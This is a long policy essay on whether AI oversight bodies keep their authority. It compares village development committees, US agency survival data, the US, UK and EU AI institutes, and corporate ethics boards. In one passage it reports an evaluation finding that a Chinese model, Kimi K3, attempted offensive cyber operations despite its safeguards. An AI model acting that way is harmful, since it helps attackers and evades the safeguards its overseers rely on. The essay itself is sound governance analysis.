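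Afghanistan's councils, the natural contrast to Indonesia's, had the backing of a ministry and foreign donors, and their secret ballots made them more like formal local government than most village committees. No controlled study can show how well they lasted, because the comparison villages began to receive the programme in spring 2012. In August 2021 the Taliban overthrew the government that had founded the councils, which lost their political sponsor and official rules at once. A stronger statute might not have protected them, since the new rulers set aside the constitution too. Indonesia's councils therefore differ from Afghanistan's as much in having a state that survived as in having a law behind them.

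Burundi's health committees had both a statute and a functioning state, yet they had little influence. Together, the cases suggest that a law helps a body exist and keeps some money coming, but that getting others to obey it takes something more.

Legal recognition can also weaken a body's ties to the people it serves. In *Village Communities and Global Development*, the economist Roger Myerson draws on Henry Maine, a legal historian who advised the British government in India in the nineteenth century. A village chief normally kept his position only as long as his neighbours approved of how he used it. When a state recognised the chief as the local lord and relied on him to collect taxes, he no longer needed their approval. Myerson cites later work by Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer, who found that this arrangement, created by outsiders, had lasting and harmful effects. More than 50 years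 after British rule ended, farm productivity was lower and infant mortality was higher in the areas of India where the British had relied on such lords.

### How strong the evidence is

The table grades each feature. "Outside CDD" marks evidence from bodies other than the village committees of community-driven development.

| Feature | Grade | What happened | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Randomised (Afghanistan) | Slightly better targeting of food aid; more embezzlement and less consultation where mandates overlapped | Worked years after the elections, but an outsider had just renewed the mandate |
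| Certain audit with public findings | Randomised (Indonesia) | Missing spending fell by eight points | Tested only while the audit threat was live |
| More villagers at meetings | Randomised (Indonesia) | No clear fall in total missing spending | Not tested |
| Secret ballot on projects | Randomised (Afghanistan) | Less influence for elite men | Better opinions of local politics faded |
| Equal numbers of men and women on project committees | Randomised (Congo) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect years later |
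| Reserved seats in elected government | Close to randomised, outside CDD (India) | Women won more open seats afterwards | Yes, with the law still in force |
| Informed monitoring of clinics | Randomised, outside CDD (Uganda) | Large gains in a small trial, few in a larger one | Yes in the small trial, which the larger one did not reproduce |
| Power over hiring | Compared across programmes, outside CDD (Kenya, India) | Better learning with the power, none from information alone | Not tested |
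| Physical assets | Compared across programmes (Sierra Leone, Congo) | Buildings outlasted committees | Yes |
| Heavy facilitation | Compared across programmes (Sierra Leone, Congo) | No change in observed behaviour | Went with longer survival of committees |
| Continued staff and grants | Single case (Sierra Leone) | Some committees survived | Cannot be separated from the original programme |
| Legal footing | Single cases (Indonesia, Afghanistan, Burundi) | Went with continued existence and funding where the state survived | Little sign of obedience |

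## How far does the village record apply to AI oversight?

The village trials bear on AI oversight only if the two cases are alike in the ways that made the committees fade. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Outsiders design village committees and AI oversight bodies alike.
2. Both depend on a sponsor.
3. Both face a party that held power before they arrived and can wait for them to go.
4. In the trials, such bodies outlived their funding only in part.
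5. So AI bodies will probably fade too, unless something else holds them up.

Every step is open to objection. Some objections are reasons to expect an AI body to do better than a village committee, and others are reasons to expect worse.

### Objections to each step

An AI safety institute has a narrower job than GoBifo had. It must get a handful of companies to hand over their models and act on what the testers find, but it does not have to change a whole community's norms. GoBifo's near-zero effects on trust and participation may therefore have little bearing on it. This objection to step 1 is largely right, and it makes the evidence on compliance, such as Olken's audits, more relevant than the evidence on norms. But companies have habits too, and a company can meet a testing requirement without accepting its purpose, for example by handing over a model two days before release, when no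 result could delay the launch.

Step 1 also fits some AI bodies better than others. A parliament that debates and passes a law has a stronger claim to act for the public than a project office or a company's legal department.

Step 2 leaves out a difference between sponsors. Donors, unlike governments, plan to leave from the start. A government can also give an AI body legal powers, such as the power to fine a company or block a release, whereas village committees sat below or outside the state. A body that rests on a minister's announcement or a company's promise lacks these powers. Even a body with a statute depends on a government that can repeal the law or stop funding the body, and that government's next leaders may never have wanted it.

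On step 3, AI developers are very different opponents from village chiefs. They are few, so an overseer can watch all of them, which no agency could do with 1,250 Congolese villages. But they are rich enough to lobby, go to court and hire away the overseer's staff, and they know more about their models than the overseer does. A villager can see whether a latrine exists, while an AI tester may need the developer's help to access a model and understand what it is doing. On balance, these differences make step 3 stronger. The best reply is that developers are newer than chiefs and face competitors, so a particular company may not survive long enough to outlast an overseer, but whichever company replaces it will have much the same reasons to resist.

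An AI oversight body may lose its hold on developers even before its sponsor leaves, because the technology changes faster than institutions do. Rules for choosing a latrine do not go out of date, but a rule that names a particular test or size of model may soon stop matching what companies build. A legislature can respond by writing general powers into law and letting the body's staff update the details. That works only if the staff can keep up, and *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) describes a discouraging precedent. In 1913 the US Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, to value the railways' assets. The job doubled the commission's size. Politicians expected it to take a decade, but even the crudest estimates were not ready until 1933, and railways changed much more slowly than AI does.

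One objection to step 5 is that a serious incident, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid, could plausibly create a public demand for oversight that no village project ever had. But crises have a mixed record. Ebola gave Sierra Leone's committees an urgent reason to act, but the follow-up found no convincing sign that they did more than other villages. The Depression created enormous demand for government action in the United States, yet Carpenter notes that few of the New Deal's bodies and programmes survived to 1950. A crisis seems to help most when an agency already has a good reputation and a plan. The US Post Office had wanted to run savings banks for years, and in 1910, after the financial panic of 1907, it won a law allowing it to do so.

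Step 4 rests on two follow-ups in poor countries that had recently been at war. It would be more convincing if bodies with statutes, salaried staff and powerful opponents also proved fragile.

### How long US government agencies last

Government agencies die more often than many political scientists used to think. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman counted only 27 terminations among 421 US agencies, but his method missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so it counted mostly survivors. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) instead followed all 426 agencies created since 1946 that were listed in the federal government's official manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis gives the share as 62%, although 251 out of 426 is 59%.

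Lewis counted 251 terminations of federal agencies over 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8% of agencies a year. The share of GoBifo villages with a committee shrank by about 5% a year between 2009 and 2016. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it or if its name, location and functions all changed, so some of the 251 were reorganisations in which the staff carried on. Still, federal agencies were not vastly more durable than village committees.

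To find out what put agencies at risk, Lewis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then:

yearly risk = usual risk at that age × e^(sum of the coefficients that apply)

An unfriendly president is one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The coefficient for an unfriendly president is 0.52, which multiplies the risk by e^0.52, or about 1.7. The table converts the main coefficients in the same way.

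| Circumstance | Risk of termination multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.5 |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | 0.9 (could be chance) |
| Unfriendly president | 1.7 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
| Country is at war | 2.6 |
| Agency was meant to be temporary | 3.7 |

A statute roughly halves the risk compared with an executive order, which more than offsets the added risk from an unfriendly president (0.48 × 1.68 = 0.81) but not from an unfriendly president whose party also controls Congress (0.48 × 1.68 × 1.95 = 1.58). Lewis also estimated that statutory agencies created by a party controlling both branches were about 20% less likely to last ten years when the other party later took over both.

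According to Lewis, statutes help agencies last because ending a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and because such agencies more easily win support on the committees that fund them. But Congress may pass laws mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and that support would then explain part of the difference. The study also leaves out advisory commissions, research institutions and multilateral agencies, which many AI oversight bodies most resemble. Purely advisory bodies are probably easier to close, so 59% may be too optimistic for them.

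An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. A safety institute could likewise disappear from the official list while another office kept testing models.

### Reputation as a source of authority

An agency can survive for decades without anyone deferring to it. Carpenter, who studied why politicians defer to some agencies and not others, says an agency has "bureaucratic autonomy" when its officials act as they think best and politicians and interest groups defer to them, even though they would have preferred something else. This is close to durable authority, except that the officials are also acting against the wishes of their own sponsors.

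Carpenter's best-known example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country, had called Pinchot's bureau "a cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's work so heavily that much of the press came to regard it as the country's leading authority on forestry. He also built an alliance that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Congress transferred the forests to his department. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law did not mention, and Cannon's allies complained but could do little to stop him.

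The Department of the Interior had much more formal power, but like Burundi's health committees, it had very little influence despite its mandate. It managed vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, and a 1902 law gave it more than $100 million to spend on irrigating dry land. It wasted that money, and Congress put all the irrigation projects under outside review.

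From these cases, Carpenter concludes that to be autonomous, an agency needs a reputation based on real ability and supporters from more than one party, class or interest group. It must also offer something that politicians cannot easily get elsewhere. This last condition is a problem for AI bodies, because a minister has little reason to side with an institute whose safety tests are worse than the developer's own.

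The agencies took a long time to earn their reputations. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, campaigned for 20 years before Congress passed a national food and drug law in 1906, and by then more than 100 organisations supported it. All three departments in Carpenter's comparison were at least a generation old by 1900. This history does not rule out quick success, but it offers no example of it. It is also limited evidence about survival, because Carpenter chose departments that lasted throughout the period. And a good reputation comes partly from winning political fights, so it is hard to say how much it explains those wins.

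### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 to give lawmakers early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The OTA had expertise and produced longer and more technical studies than the other offices that advised Congress, but few people outside Congress knew about it.

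An early director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) steered it away from controversy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 research project by two Washington think tanks, which found that members of both parties considered the OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues". But the OTA was an easy target when a new Republican majority looked for cuts in 1995, and it closed on 29 September after 23 years. Leary's *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995) described an agency widely praised for its impartial advice but little known to the public.

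The OTA's neutrality earned it respect but gave nobody a strong reason to defend it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, adds that it had a less formal role in policymaking than its sister agencies. Congress could ignore an OTA report without breaking any procedure. The statute did not protect the OTA either, because Congress could stop its funding without repealing the law, and did.

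Since 2002 the Government Accountability Office, an older and larger agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, has carried out technology assessments like those of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service describes a later study of how Congress gets scientific advice, which did not consider reviving the OTA because Congress had already built up this capacity. An AI testing team might therefore be safer as part of an established regulator than as a new and separate body, although one case is weak evidence for this.

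The OTA only advised, so it did not oversee anyone in the usual sense. Its closure shows how a sponsor can lose interest in a body, but it is not evidence of whether a company would obey one.

### When imposed institutions lasted

The best evidence against the pessimism of steps 4 and 5 comes from Napoleonic Germany. After 1792 French armies took over parts of western and northern Germany. They ended the guilds' control over who could practise a trade, dismantled what remained of feudal landholding, and brought in a civil code that made people equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) traces what happened in 19 German territories, eight of which the French had controlled. What became of the abolition of the guilds depended heavily on who ruled next.

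| Territory | Years of French control | Ruler after 1815 | What happened to the abolition of guilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | In force from 1795 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | In force from 1809 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | Reversed in 1815, restored in 1864 |
| Hanover | 3 | Old dynasty | Reversed in 1815, restored in 1869 |

Westphalia and Brunswick spent equally long under French rule, so the length of the occupation cannot explain why the reform survived in only one of them. Prussia was already inclined to reform, whereas the returning dynasties based their claim to rule on the old order. The Rhineland also had a new local elite that owed its position to the French reforms and fought successfully to keep the French codes.

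Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that the reforms made these areas richer in the long run. They estimate that 19 years of French rule raised the share of people living in towns by about 12 percentage points by 1900, although the margin of error includes zero. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject this argument. They correct 31 of the 57 reform dates. By their dates, the reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 33 years in the occupied territories and 32 years in the unoccupied ones east of the Elbe. They also say that only 5% of Germans lived under the French for more than six years, but the population figures in their own table give about 14%. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reanalysed county data from Prussia and found no economic benefit after accounting for the west already being richer than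 the east.

The critics make the stronger economic argument, but the question here is whether the rules lasted. All three studies agree that they did in the Rhineland, where Edwards confirms that the French civil code stayed in force throughout the nineteenth century. The studies disagree more about the rest of Germany. Kopsidis and Bromley date the second abolition of Brunswick's guilds to 1821, which would shrink the gap from 49 years to six.

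The conditions that helped the Rhineland's reforms would be hard to reproduce for AI. The French ruled by force for nearly two decades and changed many things at once. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the breadth of these changes, and the damage they did to the old elites, made a full return to the past impossible, but they say they cannot prove it. The old order was also already weak. Edwards notes that landlords in the Rhineland had lost much of their power by the sixteenth century.

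The role of the new elite is easier to apply to AI oversight. Rules last longer when those with influence would lose something if the rules were removed. For AI, this group might include independent testing firms, insurers, and developers that have already paid to comply and do not want rivals to avoid the cost. GoBifo created very few people with such a stake, because a committee member in a village without a grant had little to lose.

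### Which village findings carry over

The village findings most likely to apply to AI are those that do not depend on village life. The Indonesian audits are the best example, because they targeted a small group of powerful people, and the threat of public exposure and repayment could worry a company's managers too. However, AI testers have no way to establish that a model is safe that is as settled as the methods Olken's engineers used to work out what was missing from a road. The audit finding therefore applies best to things an inspector can check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time.

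The case for a clear mandate carries over to AI oversight with somewhat less confidence. If a safety institute, a data protection authority and a consumer regulator each have partial authority over the same model, a developer can deal with whichever is easiest, and none of them is clearly to blame when something goes wrong. But the harm from overlapping mandates in Afghanistan was only marginally statistically significant, and the evidence comes from village leaders distributing wheat, a very different task from overseeing AI.

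Legal footing deserves more weight for AI oversight than the village cases alone would justify, because Lewis's much larger sample supports the same conclusion, though only about whether a body survives.

Testing software that developers adopt for their everyday work might be the nearest AI equivalent of the drying floors that outlasted the committees. The comparison is loose because a company could keep using the software and ignore the institute that wrote it.

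The findings on quotas, secret ballots and facilitation apply least to AI oversight. The programmes used them to open up decisions in small communities where everybody knew the chief and many people had never spoken at a meeting. A dozen professionals on an AI oversight board do not have that problem. The failure of Congo's quotas to change women's position and the success of India's quotas are therefore both poor evidence on whether to reserve board seats for, say, consumer groups or trade unions.

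## Have quickly created government AI institutes kept their authority?

The US, the UK and the EU created three of the best-known AI oversight bodies between November 2023 and January 2024. All three still exist in December 2026. The US body has largely stopped publishing its findings and has lost much of its independence. The UK body has good access to AI companies' models but no power to compel the companies. The EU body has by far the strongest legal powers, but the main ones date only from August 2026.

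We can learn little about any of the institutes from their survival so far. If new bodies closed at the rate of 3.8% a year that Lewis found for US federal agencies, three with a combined age of nine years would all still exist about 70% of the time (0.962^9). What has happened to their work is more informative.

### The US centre and its three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Congress passed no law to establish it. Leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models.

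In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considers the renaming a substantive change because it moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

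The centre's daily work seems to have changed less than its name. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer, cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing the most capable AI models, as it had under Biden. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. It also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The Trump administration had also told it to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

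Companies also kept using the centre. In May 2026, 16 months into the term of a president from the other party, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements to let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre therefore appears to have passed the test of use. But Axios also describes a sharp turn in the White House towards testing, and the companies may have been responding to that. In the village trials, people who followed the rules while the money lasted may likewise have been responding to the money.

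The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. The change is probably unrelated to its remit, because it followed an order to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

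### Three directors and a new line of command

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House had him removed four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department told CyberScoop that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, would be acting head, and gave no reason for Fall's departure.

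*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article that ABC News published on 8 November, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

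Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports this view. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 partly because few people had a reason to defend a respected, neutral adviser. In Britain, as described below, closeness to the prime minister's office has coincided with influence. When the centre was further from the White House, other officials made the big decisions about AI models without it. But an informal arrangement gives staff nothing to appeal to if they are told to change a result, and this one came after the White House had removed one director and other officials had stopped the centre's reports.

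### Why the centre stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal broke this story on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put a new executive order into effect. The officials were worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

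President Trump had signed that order a week earlier, on 2 June. Under it, the government asks developers for voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. According to Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide which models it covers. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

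There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model finds security holes could help an attacker. But the pause didn't follow that logic closely. In late July NIST posted a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Associated Press's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research therefore has at least one exception, on cyber capability, the most sensitive subject. Khanna (2026), a letter from a House Democrat to Lutnick, says the material that had disappeared was on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study and, where appropriate, publish.

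Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", and Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also called for a stronger centre. Although the centre had defenders in both parties and among the companies it examines, an instruction from a few officials was enough to stop most of its reports.

The government also kept the new arrangements secret. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand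 over key ones. Outsiders therefore can't check whether developers are following the framework.

### When the government did stop a release

In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. In both cases an overseer required a company to act against its own preference, but that overseer was the administration, not the centre.

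Transformer describes the Mythos and Fable decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall was briefed on what the model could do and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. The evaluations appear to have had little effect on the outcome, and nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

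Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department because the department can enforce export controls. This fits Olken's Indonesian audits, which worked because the inspectors' findings had consequences. The US centre inspects but does not enforce, and those who enforce are free to ignore its inspectors. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where one agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the standards.

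### The bill to put the centre into law

A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a statute. The draft of 16 June, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would do the following:

- create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days, which would give the body a fourth name;
- let companies sign voluntary agreements to have their models evaluated, in classified or open tests;
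- allow the director to publish evaluations, without requiring it;
- include the director in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies;
- forbid any level of government to use information that a company shares with the centre to regulate the related activity;
- authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

The bill expressly gives the director no power to regulate or enforce. It would also expire five years after becoming law.

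The law's expiry date makes it weaker protection than the word "codify" suggests. In Lewis's study, a statute roughly halved an agency's risk of termination, but agencies meant to be temporary faced 3.7 times the risk of others. Multiplying the two (0.48 × 3.7) implies that a temporary agency with a statute would face about 1.8 times the risk of a permanent one created by executive order. The comparison is crude, because some temporary agencies close once they have finished their job, and Congress can renew this agency.

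Had the law been in force in 2026, the seat at White House meetings might have helped in the Mythos case. The publication clause would probably not have kept the reports coming, because it lets a director appointed by the commerce secretary decide whether to publish, and the White House had shown in April how quickly a director could lose the job. A duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would be harder to get around.

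The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. A House rule barred members from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the Science Committee's chairman also supported a higher figure and promised to revisit the question.

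That vote is the furthest the bill is known to have gone. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that by September Congress had stalled on AI legislation generally. Any bill that both chambers have not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters must start again. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). The bill passed committee unanimously, so it may survive the change of majority, but it would still need the signature of a president whose officials have spent the year taking work away from the centre.

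Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill that would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### The United Kingdom's institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a government taskforce on large AI models that had been at work since April 2023. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the first government-backed AI safety body in the world and the model for those in the United States, Japan and elsewhere, which later joined it in an international network.

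A Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Labour won the election of July 2024. In February 2025 (the OECD gives January), the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the OECD, the change added AI-enabled cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI to the institute's original remit of testing frontier models. The government also narrowed the remit by saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

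Its access to models looks solid. The OECD lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models it tests, both before and after release, and it publishes safety reports and its testing methods. Transformer adds a useful outside check. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none that the US centre had found. (The US centre may have found some that nobody made public.)

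The British institute also has a much larger budget than the US centre and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the US centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the money, but it counts $15 million for the US centre by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year.

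The UK's AI Security Institute has very little legal basis. Ministers set it up inside a government department without an act of Parliament, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. It has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer, and no company has to give it a model. Its influence depends on people and relationships. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. It also contributes to regulators' work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is the best sign in the three cases that a body affects decisions outside its own remit.

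None of this shows that developers obey the British institute. A developer has its own reasons to want to know about a security hole before criminals find it, so it gives up little by letting the institute look. Stronger evidence would be a company postponing a release it badly wanted because of the institute's findings, with no minister pressing for the delay. The published record described here contains no such case. The institute has also had a supportive government throughout. Labour kept it and found more uses for it, which is reassuring about changes of party, but the institute has not yet been tested by a government that disliked it.

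### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024. Unlike the other two bodies, it then received a law to enforce. The AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, binds companies directly in every member state. The office supervises the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

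| Date | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Developers of new general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data; the most powerful models also need risk assessments and incident reports |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce these duties and impose fines |
| August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

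Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from a developer and test its models. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Neither the American nor the British body can impose fines.

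The Act itself set the one-year delay between the duties and the fines. During that year, the office relied on a code of practice that developers could sign to show they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Most of the big developers thus accepted the rules before they could be fined, though they knew when fines would become possible.

Separately, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. National authorities do most of the enforcement of these rules. The proposal did not postpone the office's powers over general-purpose models, and it would have extended the office's remit to some products that developers build on their own models. Still, the Commission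 was willing to reopen the Act little more than a year after it took effect.

The powers legally belong to the Commission, and the office is the part of the Commission that uses them. The Commission could merge or rename the office without affecting the powers, much as the functions of the US Interstate Commerce Commission outlived the commission itself. To remove the powers, the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to amend the Act. This is far better protection than the US centre has, but it doesn't guarantee that the Commission will use the powers. It can decide not to open a case, and it also wants to attract AI investment and has to manage trade relations with Washington. Four months is too short a time to tell whether it will use them.

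### Scoring the three bodies

| Test | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it still exist? | Yes, under its third name | Yes, under its second name | Yes |
| Is it still used? | Partly: developers signed new agreements in 2026, but the White House gave classified cyber testing to other agencies | Yes: developers publish flaws it found | Partly: most big developers signed its code; its main powers are new |
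| Is it obeyed? | No sign of it; other officials made the binding decisions | Not shown; it cannot compel anyone | Too early to tell |
| Has it changed decisions outside its remit? | Little sign | Some: it advises ministers and works with regulators | Too early to tell |

All three institutes still exist. The remits of two have changed, and only the American one has clearly lost independence. Events in the United States show why existence, remit and independence should be assessed separately. The American centre lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025 but went on testing and publishing for another year. The instruction that stopped most of its reports came in June 2026, with no change of name. Anyone relying on the name as a warning sign would have raised the alarm a year early and might then have missed the real loss. The British institute seems to have kept most of its access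 after a very similar change of name.

Villages in Sierra Leone mostly lost their committees gradually, as residents stopped bothering with them. Almost the reverse happened to the US centre, whose work became so important to the government that more powerful agencies took it over.

### Law, money or usefulness?

Legal footing can't explain the gap between the American and British bodies, because neither has a statute. It may explain why the EU's powers are safer from a sudden instruction. The US experience makes a good case for that kind of protection, since a few officials undid in days what would have taken a majority of Congress to undo if a statute had imposed a firm duty to publish. But the EU's legal advantage has had only four months to produce results.

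Funding fits the pattern better. The British institute has about eight times the US centre's budget and visibly better results, and developers have reason to listen to a tester that finds flaws they missed. But a lack of money did not cause the most damaging events in the United States, which were a dismissal and an order to stop publishing. Governments also spend more on bodies they already value, so the British budget could be a result of the institute's standing as much as a cause of it. Transformer doubts that matching the British budget would by itself give the US centre authority.

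Usefulness to the sponsor looks like the strongest of the three explanations. Carpenter found that politicians defer to agencies that offer something they cannot easily get elsewhere. The British institute is its government's main source of expertise on frontier models. The US centre also has expertise, but the White House could turn to the NSA instead. The White House also distrusted the centre because the previous president had founded it and it had just hired a director from a company the White House was feuding with. However, this explanation is close to circular, because it is easy to infer a body's usefulness from how well its sponsor treated it and hard to measure it any other way. The flaws listed in the developers' documents are one independent measure, but a bigger budget could equally explain them.

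Three cases can't settle the question, and the bodies differ in ways that none of the three explanations covers. For example, the US government governs the companies' home country and can deal directly with their chief executives, so it may need a testing institute less than the UK government does. The explanations would be easier to compare if Congress raised the US centre's funding to $100 million while the White House kept control of what it publishes, because the centre would then have more money without more independence.

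## Can boards and evaluators set up by AI companies bind them?

An AI company that sets up its own overseer controls the overseer's budget, its remit and what it gets to see, and is also the party with the most reason to dislike its decisions. GoBifo had a milder form of this problem, since a chief or elder chaired about half of its committees. The best-known company-created bodies can mostly advise or publish, and few have stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

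An AI company can limit its own power over an overseer to some extent. It can put the overseer's funding in an irrevocable trust, which removes the threat of budget cuts until the money runs out. It can commit in a contract or its charter to be bound by certain decisions, though this helps only if someone other than its managers can enforce the promise. Fixed terms prevent it from dismissing members over a single decision. Giving the overseer a right to publish does not force the company to comply, but it makes ignoring the overseer more embarrassing if a regulator, customer or journalist is reading. None of these measures obliges the company to renew the arrangement when it expires.

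### Google and Axon

Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with eight outside members and four meetings planned for the year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice. The council failed because Google had picked the members by itself, so nobody had a reason to defend it when the first serious dispute over its membership arose.

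Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, did better at first. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and accepted the board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022, a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

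The resignations worked, at least for a while, because they were public. But the members could not use resignation as leverage again, and Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces. The 2019 advice therefore held for about six years, including three after the board had ceased to exist. Axon may have kept to it out of respect for the board's reasoning, or because customers and campaigners would have objected anyway.

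### Meta's Oversight Board

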